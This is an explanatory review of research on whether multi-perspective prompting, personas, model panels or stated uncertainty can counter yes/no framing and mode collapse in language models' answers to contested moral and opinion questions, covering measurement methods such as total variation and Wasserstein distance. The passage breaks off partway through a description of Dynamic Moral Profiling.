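# Can multi-perspective prompting or stated uncertainty counter binary framing in language models?

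## What binary framing is and how a range of views is measured

People ask language models many questions on which the public disagrees, such as whether someone behaved badly in a family quarrel or whether a country should abolish capital punishment. Binary framing means reducing such a question, which has a range of defensible answers, to a yes/no verdict or two opposed sides. Two common proposed remedies are to ask the model to speak from several perspectives and to ask it to put a number on its uncertainty. Whether either works depends on exactly what has gone wrong and on what the number refers to.

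A plain yes or no is the right answer to many questions. In *Position*, a paper about building models for people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if nearly everyone, whatever their background, accepts it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is only suggestive or if a sizeable part of the population holds it. Binary framing is a fault only where several answers are reasonable. They also warn of the opposite mistake, false balance, in which a model presents an unreasonable answer as a respectable view. A remedy that added viewpoints to every answer would make answers to settled questions worse.

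### Three problems under one name

Sometimes the question itself narrows the range of views, because a researcher or user allows only "yes" or "no" and leaves no room for degrees of opinion. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, 210 value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The models played survey respondents and answered either yes or no or on a scale from 0 to 10. When ratings above the midpoint are counted as support, the models supported the statements 74.5% of the time on the scale and 60.7% of the time in yes/no form. The yes/no format therefore lowered support for the statements as well as removing degrees of opinion.

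Another problem is that a model can return the same judgment every time, even when people are split. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, along with 51,776 judgments by commenters. They asked ten models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and other families for as many judgments as the humans had given. On the dilemmas that split commenters most evenly, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "Acceptable". Each such reply is defensible on its own, so the fault shows only when someone repeats the question and counts the verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) repeated questions to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 and measured how much the verdicts varied, using entropy, which is zero when all the verdicts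 agree and rises as they spread out. The models differed substantially in how consistent they were.

Stopping a model from giving the same verdict every time may not help a user much. Suppose a model answered "acceptable" 55 times in a hundred and "unacceptable" 45 times, exactly as people do. Each person who asked once would still get only one verdict, chosen by chance.

Longer answers can include more than one view but still present an issue as a contest between a side for and a side against, often an uneven one. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) point out in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* that a text can mention both sides and still favour one by giving its arguments more room, placing them earlier, or raising the other side's arguments only to dismiss them. They checked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Kimi K3, against a professional debater's lists of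 arguments on 28 topics. On average, no model put forward more than 58.4% of the listed arguments, even with a limit of 1,000 words. Because the lists sort arguments only into pro and con, they can show that an argument is missing but can't record a third position.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. A finer scale removes the two-answer question, but a model can still give nearly the same answer every time. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model a ten-point survey question 100 times, instructing it to answer as a middle-aged American man. Real respondents of that description were spread widely over the scale, with 37% at 10, while 90% of the model's answers were 5.

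A more nuanced reply can still reach the same verdict. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) describes replies that drew on a wider range of knowledge but ended in the same yes or no. A set of essays can also be evenly balanced between two sides and still miss many of the arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared human essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models. When they asked the models for a set of essays as different from one another as possible, 49.6% of the models' essays on two-sided questions supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human essays. Yet a typical model recovered only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made.

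### Base models, post-trained models and personas

The choice of model also matters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of books, articles, forum threads and other text to predict how a document continues. This produces a base model, which can only continue text. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies. This produces a post-trained model, such as the familiar chat assistants.

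Marks and his co-authors think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, it would be unsurprising for a base model to give varied answers, like a crowd, and for a post-trained model to answer like one person. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) consider this account but also suggest a simpler one, in which post-training may reduce the variety of a model's output without selecting a character. Nobody has yet settled which account is right. The concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers when many are possible is called mode collapse.

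Persona prompting is meant to bring back the other characters by telling the model to answer as a described person or as a member of a described group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) lists nine common types of prompt. They address the model directly ("You are a..."), ask it to think of somebody, or use an interview format, and they either state the group or hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". A description can be a single trait or a combination, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", an example from *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026).

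Multi-perspective prompting covers any prompt that asks a model for several viewpoints, whereas a single persona supplies one. The prompt can be a plain instruction, like the request for varied essays in the work of Kim and colleagues, or it can ask the model to write a discussion among several characters. Another method is to use many personas. Russo and colleagues drew a new age and gender for each query, in the proportions that the forum's users had reported. When a method produces one text with several voices, that text should contain the reasonable answers, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. If it produces separate replies, each answer should appear about as often as the population gives it.

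### Two ways to get percentages out of a model

A population's opinion distribution is the share of people who give each possible answer to a question. A researcher can get a model's estimate of it by asking the question many times and counting the answers, which gives a sampled distribution. The researcher can also ask the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option, which gives a verbalised distribution.

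Grief-Albert and colleagues measured both sampled and verbalised distributions, using 59 questions on economics that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans in 2019. For the sampled distribution, they collected 100 free-text replies per question and had another model sort them into the four answer options. For the verbalised distribution, they told each post-trained model to give whole-number percentages that add up to 100.

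The two methods can give different results even when the prompt states the correct distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked a model to simulate a biased coin and stated the bias in the prompt. The probabilities the model assigned to "heads" and "tails" as its next word, which determine what repeated sampling would produce, were far from the stated bias. The model came much closer when it wrote out the percentages, or a row of thirty simulated flips, in a single reply. A model can evidently describe a distribution that its own repeated answers would not follow. The description is more useful to somebody who asks a question only once, because they see one reply and not the spread across a hundred.

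### The distance between people and a model

The usual measure of how far a model's distribution lies from the human one is total variation distance. Write $H(i)$ for the share of people who choose option $i$ and $M(i)$ for the share that the model gives it. Then

$$\mathrm{TVD}(H,M)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i)-M(i)|$$

The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose 55% of people judge an action acceptable and 45% unacceptable, while the model answers "acceptable" every time. The differences are |0.55 − 1| = 0.45 and |0.45 − 0| = 0.45, which add up to 0.90, and half of that is 0.45. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains that this figure is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the distributions to match, so here 45 of every 100 model answers would have to switch to "unacceptable". With only two options, the formula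 reduces to the difference between the two shares of "acceptable", which is the measure Russo and colleagues use.

If people split 95/5, the model that always answers "acceptable" has a distance of only 0.05, so an average over mostly easy questions can almost entirely hide the repeated verdict. A model that tossed a fair coin would also score 0.05 on the 55/45 question, without using any information about what people think. For this reason, researchers usually report what an even spread over all the options would score. On the Pew questions, that figure was 0.271, averaged over the general public and six groups. The post-trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested in 2026 had a sampled distance of 0.427, which is worse than the even spread, while its base counterpart had 0.274, about the same as the even spread. With verbalised distributions, the post-trained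 model did better than the base model, with a distance of 0.185 compared with 0.223.

A distance also cannot capture distinctions that are missing from the human data. The Reddit forum lets commenters answer that everyone was at fault, or that no one was. Russo's team dropped these verdicts, which were rare. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) merged them into the two main verdicts in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a study with people that draws on the same forum. A model that matches such data perfectly has therefore only matched human judgments that were already reduced to two options.

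Total variation distance has another weakness on an ordered scale such as "very likely" to "very unlikely", because it gives the same score to a model that misses by one step and a model that misses by the whole scale. Wasserstein distance accounts for both how many answers would have to move and how many steps they would move, so it gives the near miss a smaller distance.

If everybody picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, the total variation distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is 1 step. If the model always picks the fourth, total variation is still 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 3 because it counts the steps between answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for using Wasserstein distance with opinion surveys, and *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) uses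 it for the same reason. Many researchers, but not all, divide the result by the longest possible distance to get a number between 0 and 1, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the measure assumes the answers have a meaningful order, and that the real gaps between neighbouring answers may be unequal.

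### What "60%" can mean

If a user asks a model about school uniforms and the reply includes the figure 60%, that figure could mean three things. It could be the probability that a factual claim is true, such as that uniforms reduce truancy. It could be the strength of the model's own view, with 60% meaning somewhat in favour, or the share of people who agree, such as six in ten parents. Answering whether stated uncertainty can counter binary framing requires distinguishing these meanings, because only the share describes a range of views among people.

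Confidence, strength of view and the share of people who hold a view each need a different check. A probability that a model states about its own answer is a verbalised confidence. It can be tested for calibration, which means that 70% of the claims to which the model gives 70% confidence should turn out to be true. Strength of view has no such outside test. The scale that Lu, Zhang and Wang used runs from "completely oppose" to "completely support", so a 6 means mild support from one simulated respondent, however many people agree. A survey can check a claim about the share of people who hold a view. Because that claim is factual, a model can also attach a confidence to it. For example, it could without contradiction state 95% confidence that opinion is split almost evenly.

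People also show this separation between how divided they are and how sure they are. Chen and colleagues studied 54,827 judgments on 135 dilemmas, recording the share on each side separately from the proportion of that side's comments that sounded certain. When the minority was below roughly 30%, the majority was usually more certain, but near an even split either side could be. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) predicted that its three annotators would give lower confidence ratings to texts on which they disagreed, but found a correlation of only −0.09, which was not statistically significant. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) distinguishes one person's indecision from disagreement between people in decisions about who should receive an organ, and reports that language models expressed indecision far less often than people did.

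Some researchers merge the meanings on purpose. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) ask a model to label a text, for example as offensive or not, and to state its confidence based on the strength of the evidence. They then train the model to match this confidence to the split among human annotators. If three in five annotators called the text offensive, the ideal confidence in "offensive" is 0.6. This may well be a good way to stop a model from sounding sure about borderline cases, but a reader who sees "confidence: 0.6" cannot tell that it stands for three people out of five.

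The merger also complicates testing. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, imagine a model that reports the human split exactly. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the majority label on every item, the model gives that label 60%. The usual calibration test counts the majority label as correct, so the model is right every time but only 60% confident. The test therefore marks it as badly calibrated. To pass, the model would have to give the majority label 100%, which would misreport what people think.

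## Experiments that change only the form of the question

To find out how much of a one-sided verdict comes from the question, researchers keep the topic fixed and change only the wording or the permitted answers. Lu and colleagues found that support fell from 74.5% on a scale to 60.7% in yes/no form. To test whether the models were just avoiding the word "yes", they replaced the words with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant oppose, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. Both figures are well below 74.5%, so the word alone can't account for the drop. The models simulated the same survey respondents in every format, so a change in respondents can't explain it either.

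The size of the drop depends on which ratings count as support. Every rating above the midpoint counted, so a lukewarm 6 weighed as much as a 10. Someone who would rate a proposal 6 might still answer "no" to a yes-or-no question without being inconsistent. Value statements also have no correct answer that could show which format is closer to the truth.

A second experiment, on 213 news headlines that people had already rated from negative to positive, avoids this problem. The models rated 39.9% of the headlines as positive on a six-point scale, but only 24.6% when they had to choose between positive and negative, labelled with the arbitrary letters K and L. Compared with the human ratings, the two-way answers leaned negative, while the scale answers had no consistent lean across models. The word "no" had a separate effect. When asked whether a headline was positive, the models classed 23.2%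 as positive. When asked whether it was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they classed 59.3% as positive.

### Answering "no" to both versions

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate is in trouble. One version of the question is whether to leave the call to help, and the other is whether to stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is contradictory, but language models often do it.

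The example is based on research by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, which compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with American participants. In the first study, the models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people did. Because "no" is also the cautious answer to "should I do it?", this result alone doesn't establish a bias toward "no". Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes how the researchers then reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and found that most of the models still leaned toward "no". Another study took everyday quarrels from the same Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used. The yes–no gap there averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models, according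 to 404 Media.

The bias varied between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, already named GPT-4o as an exception.

People who answered the same questions hardly showed the bias, so the yes/no format can't be the whole cause. Cheung and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had the bias, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, did not. This suggests that post-training for chat creates the bias, which can then determine the answer to a yes/no question, although the comparison covers only one model family.

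### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model may favor "no" because it rejects what was asked, because of the word itself, or because "no" comes last in the usual phrase "answer yes or no". Flipping the question can't distinguish between these explanations. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them in 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with several models run at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations. The twenty dilemmas came from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. In each, one option does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other keeps the rule.

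The design starts from two questions that differ in one word: "Do you APPROVE" of the greater-good course, and "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model's answer favours this course when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and $p_-$ the same probability when "no" is. Then

$$z=p_++p_--1,\qquad b=p_+-p_-$$

Here $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ the effect of the answer format. A model that firmly favours the course answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so both probabilities are 1, $z$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. A model that answers "no" to everything has $p_+=0$ and $p_-=1$, so $z$ is 0 and $b$ is −1, and its answers don't reveal an opinion.

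Huang next reverses the printed order, so that "yes or no" becomes "no or yes". Call the pull $d_{yf}$ when "yes" comes first and $d_{nf}$ when "no" does. An attraction to a place on the page changes sign when the order changes, while an attraction to a word stays put. That allows an exact split:

$$d_{yf}=\underbrace{\tfrac12(d_{yf}-d_{nf})}_{\text{position}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12(d_{yf}+d_{nf})}_{\text{word}}$$

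The word term still combines two effects, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. In the last step, the model answers with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang varies which letter means yes, which letter comes first, and whether the verb is "approve" or "oppose". If the model still prefers the affirmative after averaging over all these versions, a preference for a letter or position can't explain it. Huang calls this remaining preference verdict attachment. A model with strong verdict attachment tends to choose the letter for yes whether it is asked if it approves or if it opposes.

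The table below shows results for three of the models with reasoning switched off. In the first three columns, negative numbers mean a pull toward "no" or toward the last option, and 1 is the largest possible pull.

| Model | Whole yes–no effect | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
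| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the largest yes–no effect in the study, but almost all of it came from favoring the word "no" and whichever option came last, rather than from a tendency to reject proposals. When letters replaced the words, with their order balanced, the model showed no detectable preference for either verdict. This is why Huang describes the largest biases as surface effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that merely relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral choices.

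GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest verdict attachment of any configuration, yet it would pass the usual test, in which an auditor flips the question and compares the answers. This is possible because a bias against the word "yes" can cancel a bias toward affirming. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with verdict attachment of 0.26 and 0.32 in its two settings.

The importance of this effect is less clear. The effect in Luna persisted when Huang replaced A and B with other symbols. It mostly disappeared when, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Huang rewrote the whole question so that a "yes" endorsed the opposite action. The estimates then fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. Luna may be treating "approve" and "oppose" as less than exact opposites, which would be a narrower fault than a general tendency to affirm.

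Reasoning before answering reduced the surface effects in some models. It brought Sonnet 4.5's yes–no effect 0.70 closer to zero, and at the highest effort setting Luna's verdict attachment dropped to 0.22. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 no longer favored the last option but still favored the word "no". Asking for reasoning did not always produce it, and at low effort Sonnet 5 generated none on 99.1% of calls.

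### The format matters most on close calls

Huang also measured each model's stance without any yes/no question. The models rated how acceptable both courses were, in 24 versions that varied the scale, the wording and the direction. Subtracting the rating of the rule-keeping course from that of the greater-good course gives a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, with 0 as a tie. Huang then fitted the yes/no answers with

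$$p_\pm=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

where $m$ is the push from the format, and $s$ indicates how gradually the model's answers change as its stance moves from one side to the other.

For the word effect in Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, the fitted values were $m=-0.229$ and $s=0.218$. These values imply that, on a dilemma where the model's ratings are tied, it favours the greater-good course 26% of the time if "yes" supports that course and 74% of the time if "no" does. Where $\theta$ is 0.8, and the ratings clearly favour the greater-good course, the figures are 93% and 99%, a much smaller difference.

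An auditor who tests a model mainly on questions it finds easy will see little bias, however susceptible the model is. Binary framing does the most damage on contested questions, so it is likely to interfere where a trustworthy answer is most needed. But the questions a model finds close are not always the ones people dispute. A model is tied when its own ratings balance, and people may be nearly unanimous on the same dilemma.

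### When "disagree" counts as support

Statements containing "should not" add a scoring problem. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with proposals. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The proposal was "He should rob the store", "He should not rob the store", or a longer version of either that also mentioned saving the daughter. Agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" both counted as support for the robbery.

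By this count, four small models (one to four billion parameters) supported the proposed actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". Their support reached 100% under a longer negative version ("should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store"), but that wording changes more than the negation. American commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, supported the actions 25% of the time under "should", 34% under "should not" and 57% under the longer version.

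The small models' 77% means that they agreed with the "should not" statements only 23% of the time, about as rarely as they agreed with the "should" statements. They disagreed with most statements of both kinds, much like the models in Cheung and colleagues' work that answered "no" to both versions, so the 77% does not show that they approved of robbery.

Two trained annotators then read 198 of the replies, including the reasoning that followed each decision, and sorted them into five classes such as support, opposition and uncertainty. Of the 102 replies that the agree/disagree count had scored as support, 39 (38%) were not support, and 25 of those opposed the action. The sample deliberately included a higher proportion of negated statements than the full experiment, so 38% is not a general error rate for agree/disagree questions. By the annotators' coding, support across the models was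 34% under "should", 26% under "should not" and 42% under the longer negative version. Support still varied with the wording, but much less than the jump to 100% suggests.

Part of the problem was that the models had to give their decision before their reasoning, and in 13% of the coded replies the two contradicted each other. Reasoning first may help, since the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to framing as the non-reasoning version.

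Elkins and Chun also tried to replace the annotators with a model. GPT-4o mini recognised support and opposition almost as well as people did, but never used the classes for uncertainty or refusal. GPT-5 mini reduced the five classes to two. A researcher who has a model sort nuanced answers can therefore reintroduce binary framing at that step.

### Room for neutrality

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues had identified the underlying problem of forced choice two years earlier, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Of twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out and tested ten models, including GPT-3.5,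 GPT-4 and Llama 2. Neither version of GPT-4 chose a permitted answer for any proposition. Mistral 7B did so most often, for about three-quarters of them.

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the replies that did not follow the four-answer format. Of these, 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% were refusals. The format had hidden replies that were less one-sided, though they were still organised around two sides. Some published results on the "politics" of these models therefore describe positions that the models took only under pressure. In a few of the prompts they tested, that pressure included the plea "or I will lose my job".

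*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests the effect of a neutral option most directly. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, from forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from eleven countries, in every pairing and in both orders. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "No preference" in 100% of comparisons when a five-point scale offered it.

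The ranking clearly depended on the lack of a midpoint, but GPT-4o may still have a preference between nationalities. A model trained to avoid offence might choose the midpoint because it is a safe answer to an awkward question, regardless of what it chooses when no midpoint is offered. A bias found with two options can also persist on a finer scale. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) reports a bias in GPT-4o's *competence* judgments both in a forced choice between two options and on nine-point ratings.

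### What scales and free text leave out

Free text removes the yes/no words. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the stances correlated strongly with the ratings (median 0.87). This makes free text better than a yes/no question for finding out which way a model leans.

The prompt, however, asked for "the single course of action you would take", and 97.5% of replies committed to one. Röttger and colleagues' free-text prompts also told the models to agree or disagree clearly. With that instruction, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B reversed their multiple-choice answer on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. These experiments removed the multiple-choice options but still required the models to commit to an answer. This partly explains the high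 agreement between Huang's classifiers, because a reply that commits to one course is easy to classify, whereas Elkins and Chun's automated coder failed on precisely the replies that did not commit.

Rating scales allow answers in degrees, so they repair the loss of information that Lu and colleagues measured. They also introduce small format effects. Khan and colleagues found that switching between four-, five- and six-point scales shifted models' ratings of job applications. A rating is still a single respondent's view, and repeating the question adds little. When Huang repeated the same rating question, the answers were identical in 40% of the sets of repeats, even though the settings allowed them to vary.

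An average rating can't supply the missing range either. Suppose a model rates a proposal 5 out of 10 every time. That matches the average of a population in which everyone is lukewarm, but also of one in which half the people choose 0 and half choose 10. In the second population nobody gives the model's answer, so the total variation distance between the model's answers and the population's is 1. Changing the question's format can't reveal which population is the real one, because that depends on what people answered.

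## Comparisons with recorded human judgments on moral dilemmas

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They also collected 684,360 replies, each giving a verdict and a reason, which show how people divide on a question. In one post, someone asks whether it was wrong to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. One person might reply that family comes first, and another that the poster owes more to their own children.

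Russo and colleagues kept the share of human judgments on each side of a dilemma, whereas earlier researchers had typically kept only the majority or most upvoted verdict. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset has about 32 human judgments for each of its 1,618 dilemmas, and they collected the same number from each model. The gap is the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" judgments.

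### Rewriting the posts

Language models train on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might have memorized a thread instead of judging it. Models also tend to favor whoever tells the story. To limit both problems, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's slang and framing. They then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

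The rewriting reduced how much the narrators were favored. The researchers measured this with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the original posts, it was 0.12 when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator but above 0.35 when over 90% condemned them. After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

The people and the models judged different texts, which weakens the comparison. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the retellings gave the same answers about the main facts as readers of the originals 86–92% of the time. This shows that the retellings preserved the main facts, but not that the commenters would have reached the same verdicts on them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that models changed their verdicts on posts from the same forum 24.3% of the time when the posts were retold from a different point of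 view, compared with 7.5% for trivial edits. The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases, which matter most here, so the rewriting may account for some of the gap between people and models on those dilemmas.

### What the human record leaves out

The judges are English-speaking Reddit users who chose to comment, and they could read one another's replies. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of seeing others' judgments in an experiment with 2,159 people. After participants saw how forum users had split on a dilemma, they changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% when they saw no information about others' views. The figure was 27.3% among those who learned they were in the minority. Commenters who read a thread before replying may therefore shift toward the majority view, which would make the forum look more united than its users are.

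Russo and colleagues kept only two of the forum's five verdicts, the one that blames the poster and the one that blames the other party. These made up 98.6% of comments, so few comments were lost, but the two labels omit much of the nuance in those that remain. In the paper's example, a commenter who calls the refusal to pay for the brother wrong begins, "If you can afford it without putting your kids at risk". The dataset records this conditional opinion as "unacceptable". The labels also leave no room for indecision, which people expressed far more often than models in the kidney-allocation study.

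In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and Van Nuenen (2025) kept all five verdicts and gave seven older models 10,826 posts from 2022 and 2023. One poster had refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 blamed the poster, while Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 did not. GPT-4 and Mistral 7B blamed no one, and Gemma 7B blamed both sisters. The researchers picked this post because the models disagreed on it, but a two-verdict dataset could not record three of the seven answers.

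People may also prefer options that a two-way dilemma leaves out. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a course of action that reframed the conflict to each of 307 two-way dilemmas. People chose one of the additions about 61% of the time, a moderate preference given that choosing at random among the four options would give 50%. These dilemmas ask what to do rather than who was at fault, but they show how a forced choice between two options can hide what many people would prefer.

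### The gap widens as people disagree

Russo and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced. OpenAI's models came closest to people, with an average gap of about 0.25. Among single models, o1 had the smallest gap, at 0.23. The gap was 0.29 for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.31 to 0.34 for models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DBRX families. A panel that drew its verdicts from all the models had a gap of 0.22.

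Those averages look less impressive next to two simple strategies. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five bands of agreement, with the share of commenters on the majority side ranging from 50–60% to 90–100%. The midpoints of these bands give a rough estimate of what each strategy would score.

| Source of the verdicts | Gap on the most divided dilemmas | Gap on all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
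| Exactly half "acceptable" every time | about 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| The majority's verdict every time | about 0.45 | about 0.25 |
| OpenAI models | about 0.34 | about 0.25 |
| Panel of models | about 0.30 | 0.22 |

On average, the OpenAI models did no better than a baseline that splits its verdicts evenly whatever the dilemma. On the most divided dilemmas, they performed more like a judge who always gives the majority's verdict. They matched human judgments well when people agreed, but often gave a single dominant verdict when people disagreed.

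Newer models show the same pattern. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people which they preferred. The models replied in their own words but were told to commit to one course. Where people split evenly, a model's 20 replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Even some frontier models favoured the opposite action in 15–20% of the cases where people largely agreed.

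### Personas did not close the gap

One possible explanation is that a model answers like a person from one demographic group, while the forum contains a mixture. If so, giving the model the right mixture of personas should bring its verdicts closer to the human split.

Russo and colleagues tried this in two ways. The first used personas with an age and gender drawn from users' self-reports, and produced a gap of 0.29. For the second, the researchers estimated each commenter's age, gender and political leaning from the other Reddit communities where that person had posted, then gave the model these estimates as scores from −1 to +1, with an explanation of what each score meant. This produced a gap of 0.27, still slightly larger than the OpenAI models' gap with a plain prompt.

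This counts against a purely demographic explanation, because supplying the missing demographics should have helped and did not. Demographics could still matter, because a model might portray its personas inaccurately, which audits against real groups test. The paper gives one score per persona method rather than one per model. The ten models averaged about 0.29 with plain prompts, so personas did worse than the best plain-prompt results but not worse than a typical one. Even an accurate persona might not be enough, because people of the same age, gender and politics can disagree about a family quarrel.

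### Panels of different models

A panel is another way to get varied judgments. For each verdict, Russo and colleagues queried a different model, going through the pool again when they needed more. Let $M_k$ be the share of "acceptable" verdicts from model $k$, $H$ the human share and $K$ the number of models. If every model contributes equally, then

$$\left|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_k-H\right|\le\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|M_k-H|$$

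The panel's gap can't be larger than its members' average gap. It is smaller only when some members output "acceptable" too often and others too rarely, so that their errors partly cancel. The members' average gap was 0.29 and the panel's was 0.22, so some errors canceled, but the panel's gap was only 0.01 smaller than that of o1 alone.

Sachdeva and Van Nuenen found that Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Mistral 7B blamed either everyone or no one in 75%. Models with such fixed habits will disagree about an easy dilemma as readily as a hard one, so not all variety in a panel is useful. The pooled votes still carried some information. When more models chose "not at fault" or "at fault", a larger share of Redditors, on average, had said the same.

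Panels of models may now offer less variety. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families and found that, on average, at least 83% of them agreed, even where people split evenly. In ten coin tosses, an average of about 62% land on the more common side. If 83% of the panel takes one side and people are evenly divided, the gap between the panel and people is about 0.33, close to what Russo and colleagues found for their panel on the most divided dilemmas. The questions and answer options differed from those in the 2025 study by Sachdeva and Van Nuenen, so the comparison can't establish that models have become more alike. But the high agreement suggests that someone who asks several current assistants for advice will often get the same recommendation.

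### A narrower set of reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts. They used a language model called Value Kaleidoscope to extract 3,783 expressions of values from these rationales. Automatic clustering and review by five people reduced these to 60 values, such as autonomy, loyalty and privacy.

Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also in people's top ten. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up only 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Russo and colleagues call the mismatch in both the spread of verdicts and the variety of values the pluralistic moral gap.

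The exact percentages depend on how the researchers grouped thousands of phrases, and the automatic clusters overlapped heavily before people revised them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) used a different method and reached a consistent result on a related question, whether models that agree with people's verdicts also share their reasons. It compared human and model rationales on 500 moral judgments and found that models often matched the majority's label but weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promise-keeping differently.

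### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If models lean on too few values, a prompt might supply others. This is the idea behind Dynamic Moral Profiling, which Russo and colleagues built from the human rationales:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human rationales. These frequencies form a general profile, $G_0$.
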